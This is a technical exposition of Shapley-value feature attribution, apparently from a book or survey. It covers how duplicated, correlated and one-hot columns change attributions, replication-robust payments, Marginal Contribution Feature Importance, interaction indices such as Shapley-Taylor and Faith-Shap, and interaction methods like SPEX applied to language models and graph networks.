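Datasets often contain the same information more than once. A hospital may store a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a laboratory may measure several proteins that rise and fall together. Shapley values divide credit among columns, so an extra column can change the attributions even if every prediction stays the same.

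### Whether the model uses the copy

A model outputs 10·A, where A is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and we want to explain its output when A = 1. The data also has a column A′ that always equals A, but the model ignores it. Baseline removal with a baseline of zeros gives 10 to A and 0 to A′. Under conditional removal, each column reveals the other's value, so they get 5 each.

A model trained on both columns may use both. The data can't determine how, because many models give the same prediction on every row:

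| Model | Baseline removal: A, A′ | Conditional removal: A, A′ |
|---|---|---|
| 10·A | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |
| 7·A + 3·A′ | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |
| 5·A + 5·A′ | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| 10·max(A, A′) | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Under conditional removal, symmetry always forces equal shares for the two duplicated columns. Under baseline removal, it does so only if the model treats the columns interchangeably, as in the last two rows.

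### Copying changes the credit of other features

Copying A can also change the attribution of a feature unrelated to A. In the examples below, the explicand is all ones, the baseline is all zeros, and A1 and A2 are the two copies of A.

| Model | B | Each column of A | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12·B·A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12·B·max(A1, A2) | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 12·max(A, B) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12·max(A1, A2, B) | 4 | 4 | 8 |

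In the product, the output appears once B and at least one copy of A are present. B completes this combination in the two thirds of orderings where it doesn't arrive first, so it gets 8 of the 12 units. In the maximum, whichever column arrives first gets all 12 units, so each of the three gets 4. Copying A therefore raises B's credit when the model needs both features and lowers it when either is enough.

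Under baseline removal, the effect of duplicating A depends on how the model combines the copies. If it averages them, as in 12·B·(A1 + A2)/2, B still gets 6 and each copy gets 3. Under conditional removal, the credit doesn't depend on how the model combines the copies. If A and B are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, B gets 8 and each copy gets 2, even if the model ignores one of the copies.

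*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* derives this effect for conditional removal in general. With two features, B's contribution on its own and its contribution after A each have a weight of 1/2. Once A has a copy, the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The paper points out that this affects fairness audits. Suppose A is a sensitive feature and its copy is a harmless-looking proxy. For the same product model, an auditor who left out the proxy would report 6 for A, and an auditor who included it would report 2.

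### The result for k copies

Suppose a game has n features, and we add copies of feature A until there are k identical columns. Assume that a copy adds nothing once another copy is present. Then in any ordering of the features, only the first copy receives credit, and it receives what A would have contributed to the features before it.

The copies' total is the average of this amount. The probability that exactly c of the other n − 1 features arrive before the first copy is:

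p_k(c) = k · [(n − 1)!/(n − 1 − c)!] · (n + k − 2 − c)!/(n + k − 1)!

The factor in square brackets counts the ways to fill the first c places with other features. Any of the k copies can come next, and the remaining n + k − 2 − c columns can follow in any order. If z(c) is A's average marginal contribution to coalitions of c other features, then:

total for the copies = Σ p_k(c)·z(c)

Each copy gets 1/k of the total. With three original features, the probabilities are:

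| Identical columns | No other feature first | One first | Two first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 4/15 | 1/15 |

With more copies, one is more likely to arrive early, so the copies' total credit depends increasingly on what A contributes to small coalitions. As the number of copies k grows, this total approaches the value of A alone. It is 12/(k + 1) for 12·B·A, which approaches 0, and 12k/(k + 1) for 12·max(A, B), which approaches 12.

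Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, give an equivalent formula for submodular games, in which a player never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one inside it. They prove that copying never lowers the total in such games. The formula also holds without submodularity, since the argument above assumes only that extra copies are redundant.

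Duplicating a feature can move it from first to last in the ranking. In the worked example, where x1, x2 and x3 have attributions 6, 4 and 2, x1 adds 2 on its own, an average of 4 when joined to one other feature, and 12 when joined to both. If x1 is duplicated and the model uses the maximum of the two copies, their combined attribution is 2/2 + 4/3 + 12/6 = 4.33. Each copy gets 2.17, which is now the lowest attribution because x2 rises to 5.17 and x3 to 2.5, although the prediction would still fall to 0 without both copies.

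*Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a feature's importance is obscured mainly because its credit is divided among duplicate columns. An outcome is true when f1 is true and at least one of f2 and f3 is true, and a coalition's value is the information it provides about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3. After three copies of f1 are added, each of its four columns gets 0.15, while f2 and f3 get 0.18 each. The four columns still get about 0.59 in total, so a reader who added them up would not be misled much, but a reader who looked only at the ranking would be, because every column of f1 now ranks below f2 and f3.

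### Correlated columns as partial copies

Exact copies are rare, but correlated columns behave like partial copies under conditional removal. Suppose the model is again 10·A and ignores a second column. Both columns are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. If both equal 1 in the explicand, A gets 10 − 5ρ and the other column gets 5ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, the shares are 5.5 and 4.5, close to the equal split for an exact copy.

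Han and colleagues prove a related result for sellers who add a little noise to disguise their copies. If a noisy copy adds at most ε once another is present, k noisy copies together get at most k·ε more credit than k exact ones. The results for exact copies are therefore a good guide to close copies.

One-hot encoding, which turns a category into several yes-or-no columns, also produces overlapping columns. Hwang and colleagues give the example of smoking status stored as "smoker = yes" and "smoker = no". An explanation may attribute a patient's low predicted risk of lung cancer both to "smoker = no" being true and to "smoker = yes" being false.

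With more than two categories, the columns carry only partly overlapping information. Suppose a score depends only on which of three equally common regions an applicant lives in. Her own region is worth 12 points and each of the others is worth −6, so the average is 0. Under conditional removal, the column for her own region is enough to determine the score, so it is worth 12 alone. Knowing only that she does not live in one of the other regions leaves two possibilities, which average 3, so that column is worth 3 alone. The Shapley values are 7 for her own region's column and 2.5 for each of the others.

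These add up to 12, as they should. But when another feature interacts with region, the columns' total no longer equals the credit region would get as a single player. If we multiply the score by an independent feature B that is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and B is 1 for this applicant, then region and B get 6 each when region is a single player. When region is three columns, B gets 7.5 and the columns get 4.5 in total.

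### Measured effects

In 2020, Catav and colleagues reported a gene-expression experiment using 50 genes from 571 patients. They defined a coalition's value as how well a logistic regression on its genes predicted breast cancer subtype. When they added three copies of the gene with the highest Shapley value and ranked the genes again, the gene that had been third took first place. On a distance scale where 0 means no change, the ranking of the top three changed by 1.00, but the ranking of the top 50 changed by only 0.04, because most of the disruption was at the top of the list.

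Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, measured how one-hot columns affect attributions. They trained a random forest on census data with four categorical features: marital status, type of employer, race and education. For 5,000 people, they compared the sum of each feature's column attributions with the value the feature gets when its columns are treated as a single player. The two methods ranked the four features differently in 10% of cases. For one person, education looked important under the sum but unimportant as a single player. In a simulated example, the sum often had the wrong sign.

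The 2025 experiments by Hwang and colleagues concern a wider problem than duplication, since putting ages into bands changes the values in a column without copying it. They found that this could move age by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Neither dataset has more than 16 features, so the ranking apparently counts one-hot columns separately, and part of the movement may reflect how many columns the other features occupy. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost 0. They measured the importance of race by summing over its columns, a practice that Amoukou and colleagues criticise.

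### The case for splitting credit

Splitting credit equally is sensible for measuring what each column adds. Suppose two sellers offer a buyer identical data. Leave-one-out gives each seller 0 credit, because removing one seller's data leaves the other's copy. Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018), in *A Marketplace for Data*, use this case to argue for the Shapley value, which gives each seller half the credit.

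Williamson and Feng offer a similar defence, preferring to give two collinear predictors equal positive values rather than give both zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote this defence but doubt that it solves the problem. If an outcome depends on one feature and the dataset contains d identical columns of it, each column gets 1/d of the explained variance. With 50 columns, each gets 2%, and the feature looks unimportant.

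Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. The 2% describes one of 50 interchangeable columns fairly, but it describes the underlying factor poorly. A doctor who wants to know whether inflammation matters shouldn't see a lower score because the laboratory measured it in more ways.

### Grouping columns before attribution

The most direct remedy is to treat the columns that record one factor as a single player. In the product example, grouping A1 and A2 restores the split of 6 and 6. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* proves that, under conditional removal, grouping the columns of an encoded categorical feature gives every feature the attribution it would have without the encoding.

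Grouping one-hot columns into a single player also ensures that baseline and marginal removal always keep a valid combination of their values. If the columns are separate players, these rules can create an applicant who lives in two regions at once, or in none.

*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* recommends the Owen value for encoded categories. The Owen value gives the group the same total and divides that total among the columns.

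Grouping works well for one-hot columns, since everyone agrees which ones belong together. Correlated measurements are harder to group. An analyst could put 50 related genes into one group or five, and the choice would affect the credit of every other feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues suggest removing repeated features first or choosing one representative of each group, but the analyst would still have to decide which features belong together.

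If one column is known to derive from another, asymmetric Shapley values can use that causal knowledge. They give the derived column no credit if it is fully redundant, and they leave the other attributions as they would be without it.

### Payments that resist copying

In a data market, a seller can copy a column on purpose. Agarwal and colleagues start with two sellers who offer identical data and each get 1/2 of the payment. If the first seller lists her data twice, the three identical columns split the payment equally and she collects 2/3. They therefore propose robustness to replication, which requires that a seller's original and copies together earn no more than the original would have earned alone, apart from a small tolerance.

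To meet it, they multiply each column's Shapley value by a penalty:

exp(−λ · the sum of the column's similarities to all other columns)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the first seller gets 1/(2e), about 0.18, if she lists her data once and 2/(3e²), about 0.09, if she lists it twice, so she no longer gains by copying.

The market gives up efficiency. In this example it pays out only 37% of the money when both sellers are honest, and 14% after the copying. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no rule can both pay out the full amount and resist copying if sellers are anonymous. With anonymous sellers, the market has no way to distinguish whether three identical columns came from three sellers or two, so if it pays out everything in equal shares, a seller with two of the columns gets 2/3 of the money.

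The penalty also reduces payments to honest sellers whose data is similar. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) describes the method as a heuristic. The penalty seems a poor fit for explaining a prediction, because nobody copies columns to gain credit and the attributions would no longer add up to the prediction. An analyst also knows where the columns came from and can group them instead. The Banzhaf value also resists copying, but its shares don't add up to the full amount either.

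### Marginal Contribution Feature Importance

Catav and colleagues take a different approach and replace the Shapley axioms. They want to measure how much a feature matters to a real phenomenon, such as a disease, so v(S) is how well the features in S predict the outcome. They assume that an extra feature never makes the prediction worse. Their three axioms are:

- Marginal contribution: a feature's importance is at least what it adds when all the other features are present.
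- Elimination: removing other features from the dataset never raises a feature's importance.
- Minimalism: the importance of every feature is the smallest that the first two axioms allow.

The only rule that satisfies all three is Marginal Contribution Feature Importance, or MCI, which gives each feature its largest marginal contribution to any coalition:

MCI_i = max over S of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

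Let S be the coalition to which feature i contributes most. If we remove every feature outside S except i, then i makes its largest contribution when added to all the remaining features, so the first axiom requires its importance to be at least that large. By the elimination axiom, its importance in the full dataset can't be lower. The rule that assigns each feature its largest contribution also satisfies both axioms, so it is the smallest rule that does.

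This uniqueness result is less impressive than Shapley's because minimalism requires the smallest solution, and there can't be two. The theorem therefore mainly shows that one exists. The elimination axiom does more to determine the rule's form, and it prevents copying from lowering a feature's importance. Copies also don't create larger contributions, so every feature's MCI stays the same.

MCI keeps symmetry and dummy but gives up efficiency and additivity. The importances add up to at least the value of the full set, and a feature's importance in a sum of two games is at most the sum of its importances in each. In 12·B·A, each feature gets 12, for a total of 24. Adding a second copy of A raises the total to 36.

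MCI also gives the same scores to some very different games. Both features get 12 in 12·max(A, B), where either one is enough, just as they do in the product, which needs both. Because MCI assumes that adding features never lowers the value, it can't be used for most explanations of single predictions, where a feature can lower the output.

In the breast cancer experiment, the copies did not change MCI's top three. Catav and colleagues also checked whether each method gave high ranks to genes with known links to breast cancer. For the top three, MCI got a perfect score of 1.00 and the Shapley value got 0.77. This is weak evidence for MCI in particular, because ranking genes by how well each one alone predicts the subtype also scored 1.00, and it matched MCI for the top five and top ten. When coalition values are estimated from limited data, MCI also tends to be too high because it takes the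 largest of many noisy contributions, whereas the Shapley value averages much of the noise away.

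## Shapley indices for interactions between features

A Shapley value doesn't show whether a feature's attribution comes from its effect alone or from its interactions with other features. With an explicand of ones and a baseline of zeros, the model 15·x1 + 15·x2 + 15·x3 + 15·x4 gives each feature an attribution of 15. So does the model 60·x1·x2·x3·x4, although each feature in it has no effect unless the other three are present. Shapley residuals show that the second model contains interactions, but they don't divide its output among them.

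Interaction indices do this by giving numbers to sets of features as well as to single features. Analysts usually limit the size of the sets, because 20 features form more than a million sets. The largest size allowed is called the order of the explanation. At order 1, the main indices all reduce to the Shapley value, but at order 2 they give different numbers for the product above.

### Measuring an interaction

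Two features interact when the marginal contribution of one depends on whether the other is present. The discrete derivative measures this dependence. For features i and j and a coalition T that contains neither:

Δ_{i,j} v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

This is what i adds when j is present minus what i adds when j is absent. A positive value means that the two features complement each other, and a negative value means that they are partly redundant, as in "1 OR 1". Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the general form for a set S:

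Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|}·v(T ∪ L)

When T is empty, this is the Harsanyi dividend of S. For any other T, it is the sum of the dividends of all sets that contain S and lie inside S ∪ T. In the three-feature example with dividends 2, 4 and 6, the derivative for x1 and x2 is 4 when x3 is absent and 4 + 6 = 10 when x3 is present. A pair's interaction therefore depends on which other features are present, as a single feature's marginal contribution does, so an index has to average over coalitions.

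### Why the four axioms are no longer enough

The classical axioms extend easily to sets of features. Linearity stays the same. The dummy axiom requires an index of 0 for every set of two or more features that includes a dummy feature, and symmetry requires equal indices for two sets that differ only by exchanging symmetric features. Efficiency requires the indices for all sets up to the chosen order to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

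To see what goes wrong, we can repeat Shapley's uniqueness proof for the product model at order 2. Symmetry gives all four features the same number a and all six pairs the same number b. Efficiency then requires:

4a + 6b = 60

At order 1, the equation 4a = 60 had one solution. At order 2, there are two unknowns but still only one equation, and one solution is a = 15 and b = 0. An index that gives every feature its Shapley value and every pair 0 satisfies all four axioms in every game, even when features interact. Uniqueness at order 2 therefore requires another condition that fixes a or b, and the indices differ in that condition.

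### The Shapley interaction index

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatized the Shapley interaction index in 1999, extending a measure for pairs that Guillermo Owen had proposed in 1972. It averages the discrete derivatives of a set S:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆N∖S} |T|!·(n − |T| − |S|)!/(n − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S v(T)

For a single feature, this is the Shapley value. In the product model, the derivative of a pair is 60 when the other two features are both present and 0 otherwise. The coalition of those other two features has a weight of 2!·0!/3! = 1/3, so each pair gets 20.

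The index keeps linearity, dummy and symmetry and adds the recursive axiom. Under this axiom, the interaction of a pair i and j equals i's Shapley value when j is always present minus i's Shapley value when j is always absent. In the product model, x1 gets 20 when x4 is always present, because the model becomes 60·x1·x2·x3, and 0 when x4 is always absent, so their interaction is 20. Interactions for larger sets follow in the same way from those for smaller ones, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value extends to sets of every size.

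The index violates efficiency because the single features already receive the whole 60 and the six pairs receive another 120. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, point out that the excess depends on the model. If the model is a product of n features with a total value of 1, the values for the pairs add up to n/2.

This is a serious fault if the analyst wants to divide the prediction among the features. It matters less if she only wants to know how strongly two features interact, because 20 is still the change in x1's Shapley value when x4 goes from absent to present. Calculating the index exactly requires all 2ⁿ coalition values.

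### SHAP interaction values and n-Shapley values

Lundberg and colleagues made the index efficient for pairs by changing the numbers for single features. Their SHAP interaction values form a table with a row and a column for each feature. Each pair's interaction is split equally between its two cells, and the diagonal holds what remains of each feature's SHAP value, which they call its main effect:

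main effect of i = φ_i − ½·Σ_{j≠i} I({i, j})

In the example with fever and cough, Model A has an interaction of 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20. Half of it goes to each symptom, which leaves each with a main effect of 30 − 10 = 20. Model B adds 10 points for a cough. Its interaction is still 20, and only the main effect of cough changes, from 20 to 25. The table shows this, but cough's SHAP values of 30 and 35 alone don't show whether its main effect or the interaction changed.

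For tree ensembles, their algorithm calculates interactions with feature j by explaining the prediction once with j fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent. For M features and T trees of depth D with at most L leaves each, the running time is of order TMLD², which is M times the order for ordinary SHAP values.

Lundberg and colleagues also wrote that SHAP interaction values have uniqueness guarantees similar to those of SHAP values. The guarantee is weaker than this suggests because it depends on the recursive axiom, which is harder to defend than symmetry or dummy. Without that axiom, many other pairs of numbers would satisfy efficiency.

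In the product model, the main effect of each feature is 15 − ½·(20 + 20 + 20) = −15. This negative value only compensates for the 120 units assigned to the pairs. It can't mean that x1 counts against the prediction, because no feature ever lowers this model's output.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, extended the correction to any order n. In their n-Shapley values, sets of size n get the Shapley interaction index, and smaller sets get their number from the previous order plus a correction:

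Φ_S^n = Φ_S^{n−1} + B_{n−|S|}·Σ I(S ∪ K)

The sum covers every K outside S that brings the set up to size n. The B's are the Bernoulli numbers, starting with B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6 and B₃ = 0, which are exactly the coefficients that restore efficiency at every order. For the product model, the recursion gives:

| Order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | – | – | – |
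| 2 | −15 | 20 | – | – |
| 3 | 0 | −10 | 30 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Every row adds up to 60 when we count the values for all four features, six pairs and four triples. At the highest order, the values are the Harsanyi dividends, and here they describe the model perfectly. At lower orders, the signs depend on the maximum order the analyst chose. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses the same recursion for games based on causal models.

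### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues kept efficiency but replaced the recursive axiom with the interaction distribution axiom. It applies to unanimity games, which have value only when every member of a set T is present. In such a game, a set strictly inside T gets 0 unless it has the maximum size k. In the product model at order 2, this makes a = 0, so 6b = 60 and each pair gets 10.

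The result is the Shapley-Taylor index. Sets smaller than k get their own Harsanyi dividend, and sets of size k get:

I(S) = (k/n)·Σ_{T⊆N∖S} Δ_S v(T)/C(n − 1, |T|)

The index can also be described using random orderings. For a pair, it is the discrete derivative at the coalition of features that precede both members, averaged over all orderings. In the product model, the derivative is 60 only if the pair comes last, which happens in one sixth of orderings. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* notes that efficiency holds in each ordering separately, so it also holds under any other weighting of the orderings. As with single features, symmetry rules out the unequal weights.

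Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the indices on the model x1 + x2 + x3 + c·x1·x2·x3. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 1 to each feature and c/3 to each pair, which is easy to read from the formula. SHAP interaction values give c/2 to each pair and a main effect of 1 − c/6 to each feature, which becomes negative when c exceeds 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but then the total would be wrong.)

Their other example, a majority vote, is less convincing. Suppose a game with three features is worth 1 when at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, which they find unexpected. But 0 is a fair average, because two features complement each other when the third is absent (a derivative of 1) and are redundant when it is present (a derivative of −1). The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 because it puts twice as much weight on the case where the third feature is absent.

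The emphasis on small coalitions can hide how a model behaves elsewhere. Tsai and colleagues describe 11 workers who each add 1 unit of output, while every pair loses 0.2 units through friction, except that a worker alone produces nothing. All 11 together also produce nothing, since 11 − 55·0.2 = 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives 0 to every worker and every pair, although every team of 2 to 10 workers produces something. Their own index, Faith-Shap, gives each worker 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 in the description.

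### Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap extends the regression behind Kernel SHAP, which has one coefficient for each feature. Tsai and colleagues add a coefficient for every set of up to ℓ features and minimise:

Σ_S π(S)·[v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤ℓ} I(T)]²

They call a rule faithful if it solves a problem like this for some positive weights π. Efficiency then requires infinite weight on the empty and full coalitions, so that the fit is exact there. Linearity, symmetry and dummy force the remaining weights to be the SHAP kernel. Faithfulness is therefore the only condition added to the classical axioms.

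Sets of the maximum size get a weighted average of discrete derivatives:

I(S) = (2ℓ − 1)!/((ℓ − 1)!)² · Σ_{T⊆N∖S} (ℓ + |T| − 1)!·(n − |T| − 1)!/(n + ℓ − 1)! · Δ_S v(T)

In the product model, the weight for a pair is 6·3!·1!/5! = 0.3, so each pair gets 0.3·60 = 18. Efficiency requires the values for the four features and six pairs to sum to 60. The pairs contribute 6·18 = 108, so each feature gets (60 − 108)/4 = −12.

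Tsai and colleagues regard recursion and interaction distribution as less natural than the original axioms, which seems right. But faithfulness is also a substantial assumption, because it restricts the choice to rules that minimise a squared error. An analyst who doesn't plan to predict the values of other coalitions may have no reason to want such a rule.

Regression has the practical advantage of needing few model evaluations. Tests on movie reviews of 15 words and bank data with 17 features measured how many evaluations each index needed to bring the average squared error for pairs below 0.001.

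| Index | Movie reviews | Bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The paper estimated only Faith-Shap by regression, with a penalty that favours few interactions, and sampled orderings for the other two indices, so its comparison partly reflects the difference in estimators. Calculating any of the three exactly would take 32,768 evaluations for a review and 131,072 for a bank customer.

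### The four-feature example compared

The next table shows how well each index reproduces the product model at order 2. We predict a coalition's value by adding the index's numbers for all the features and pairs inside it.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | 1 present | 2 present | 3 present | 4 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 15 | 20 | 15 | 50 | 105 | 180 |
| n-Shapley | −15 | 20 | −15 | −10 | 15 | 60 |
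| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −12 | 18 | −12 | −6 | 18 | 60 |
| Actual value | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Faith-Shap has the smallest error under the SHAP kernel, 495, by construction. The n-Shapley values come close with 525, and the Shapley-Taylor index has 975. However, the Shapley-Taylor index is the only efficient index in the table that correctly assigns zero effect to each feature alone. Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values predict larger coalitions better, but their single-feature values have no meaning by themselves.

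The three numbers for pairs are averages of the same curve. If each of the other features is present with probability t, a pair's expected derivative in the product model is 60t², because both of the others must be present. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the Shapley interaction index as the plain average of such a curve over t from 0 to 1, which is 20 here. The Shapley-Taylor index weights the curve by 2(1 − t), which gives more weight to small coalitions and yields 10. Faith-Shap weights it by 6t(1 − t), which gives more weight to medium-sized coalitions and yields 18. An analyst who chooses between these axioms is in effect choosing which coalition sizes count most.

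### Functional ANOVA and additive models

Statisticians have long split functions into similar parts. Functional ANOVA, which goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, writes a model as a constant plus a function of each feature, a function of each pair, and so on. When the features are independent, each part is what remains of the average output given those features after subtracting the parts for smaller sets:

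f_i = E[f | x_i] − E[f]

f_{i,j} = E[f | x_i, x_j] − E[f | x_i] − E[f | x_j] + E[f]

These are the Harsanyi dividends under conditional removal. Herren and Hahn accordingly describe SHAP as a way of dividing up the ANOVA components.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove a more general correspondence between removal rules and ways of splitting the model into components. A removal rule defines one such split if it gives the correct prediction for the full set of features and its value for a coalition depends only on the features present. Conversely, every such split defines a removal rule. What counts as an interaction therefore depends on the removal rule as well as the model.

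In the earlier example of x1·x2 at (2, 10), the pair's component is 20 if both features average 0, but 9 if both average 1. The decomposition of the four-feature product changes even more. With a baseline of zeros, it had a single component of 60, but if each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, marginal removal gives each of the 15 nonempty sets a component of 3.75.

A generalized additive model sums functions of single features, and some versions also include functions of small groups of features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if no group has more than n features, the n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices of order n agree and recover these functions exactly. This holds for marginal removal, and for conditional removal if the features are independent. The indices disagree only when the model contains interactions among more than n features, so disagreement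 is a sign that n is too low.

Independence matters for conditional removal because correlation between features can create interactions that the model doesn't have. The residuals for x1 + 3·x2 showed such an interaction, which is −2 when the correlation is 0.5.

Bordt and von Luxburg also measured how much interaction trained classifiers contain. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of similar examples, had a high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than a GAM with none. On the more complex datasets, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM. High-order interactions were hard to estimate. In a test with a checkerboard pattern, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely but could only detect a seven-way one, even with up to a million samples. Using too few samples produced false lower-order interactions.

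### Interactions in language models

The number of possible interactions becomes unmanageable for long texts. A text of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 pairs and more than 8 trillion sets of five words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark published with shapiq, a 2024 software package for Shapley interactions, has no dataset with more than 20 features.

SPEX avoids listing all the sets by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It hides many selections of words, records the model's output each time and looks for the largest Fourier coefficients of the resulting game. Each coefficient is the weight on a function that depends on whether an even or odd number of the words in a set are present.

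The search uses ideas from error-correcting codes. SPEX chooses which words to hide so that the coefficients fall into groups, some of which contain only one large coefficient. Changing which words are hidden flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its set of words.

Kang and colleagues use Fourier coefficients because these are less sensitive to noise than Harsanyi dividends. Computing the dividend of ten words involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of 0.1 in the outputs produce a typical error of 3.2 in the dividend. A Fourier coefficient averages over the outputs, so its error stays small. However, a game with few nonzero terms in one representation may have many in the other. The product of four features has one nonzero dividend but 16 nonzero Fourier coefficients, each 3.75 in size.

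On three datasets, SPEX predicted the outputs for randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than single-feature methods, and it handled about 1,000 inputs. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) cautions that these annotations only list the sentences, so they can't confirm how the model combines them. It also notes that the method had been tested on only a handful of datasets.

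Kang and colleagues also examined a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the familiar version. This is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't establish it.

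SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for a text with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using a pattern in the interactions. When a set of words had one of the largest coefficients, usually more than 80% of the sets formed by dropping one word did too. Boosted trees learn such nested patterns well, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the language model's output on masked inputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full tree model.

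The same method can treat parts of a model as players. Butler and colleagues applied it to attention heads, the components that move information between words, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Interactions within a layer mattered more in deeper layers, and by accounting for interactions they could remove more heads than with a single-feature method.

The accuracy measure in both papers gives every selection of words equal weight. With 256 words, almost every random selection keeps between 104 and 152 of them, so a high score mostly reflects how the model handles texts with about half their words removed. Shapley values give far more weight to nearly complete and nearly empty inputs. This probably helps explain why Butler and colleagues report that SHAP scores worse on this measure than always predicting the average output.

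Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, use trees to estimate the indices themselves. Their method, ProxySHAP, relies on linearity:

I(v) = I(tree model) + I(v − tree model)

For each interaction, it calculates the first part exactly in time proportional to the number of tree nodes, whereas the running time of the step that ProxySPEX uses can grow exponentially with tree depth. It estimates the second part from the same model runs. Additivity has a clear practical use here, though it may be hard to defend as a principle of fairness.

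Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. The correction for the second part doesn't always help, because a bound on its variance scales as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs for interactions of order k among n features. For triples among 100 features, the number of runs should be well above 10,000. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players.

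*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (2025) computes the Shapley-Taylor index by representing the game as a chain of small tables of numbers. This avoids listing every coalition when the game has a compact representation of this kind. The paper concludes that the difficulty of the calculation depends on the representation rather than the index.

### Interactions in graph networks

Graph neural networks take objects and the connections between them as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. GraphSHAP-IQ calculates exact Shapley interactions of any order for such networks, with the atoms as players. *TopoSHAP* (Papillon and Miolane, 2026) instead explains networks whose inputs explicitly include larger structures, such as rings of atoms. It treats every atom, bond and ring as a player and calculates an ordinary Shapley value for each. On benchmarks with known answers, it matched or outperformed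 graph-based explanation methods and ran up to 112 times faster.

TopoSHAP can assign a value to a group of atoms, such as a ring, but it is not an interaction index. A ring remains in the game when one of its atoms is absent. Its Shapley value therefore measures the effect of the ring as a separate input to the network, not whether its atoms contribute more together than apart. However, the four classical axioms are enough to determine the values because each structure is a single player.

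## Banzhaf values, semivalues and Owen values

The Shapley value belongs to a family of rules that average marginal contributions, and changing one of its axioms gives other rules in that family. Dropping efficiency gives the semivalues, which include the Banzhaf value. Requiring symmetry only between features in the same group, and between the groups as wholes, gives the Owen value.

### How each axiom narrows the choice

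Weber's theorem on random-order values has a counterpart without efficiency. Its axioms are linearity, the broader dummy axiom and monotonicity, which is the condition that rules out negative attributions when adding a feature never lowers any coalition's value. Exactly the rules of this form satisfy all three:

φ_i(v) = Σ p_i(S)·[v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the coalitions S that don't contain i, and the weights p_i(S) are nonnegative and add up to 1. Game theorists call these rules probabilistic values. Linearity makes each attribution a weighted sum of coalition values. A feature that adds nothing must get 0, so the weights on v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) must cancel, which leaves only marginal contributions. The weights add up to 1 because a feature that always adds 1 must get 1, and monotonicity rules out negative weights.

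Each feature can still have its own weights. Symmetry makes the weights the same for every feature, so that they depend only on the size of the coalition. This gives the semivalues that Neyman, Dubey and Weber characterized. Adding efficiency leaves only the Shapley value. The table shows how many weights an analyst could still choose freely with three features.

| Axioms | Rules that remain | Free choices |
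|---|---|---|
| Linearity, dummy, monotonicity | probabilistic values | 9 |
| The same, plus efficiency | random-order values | 5 |
| The same, plus symmetry | semivalues | 2 |
| The same, plus both | Shapley value | 0 |

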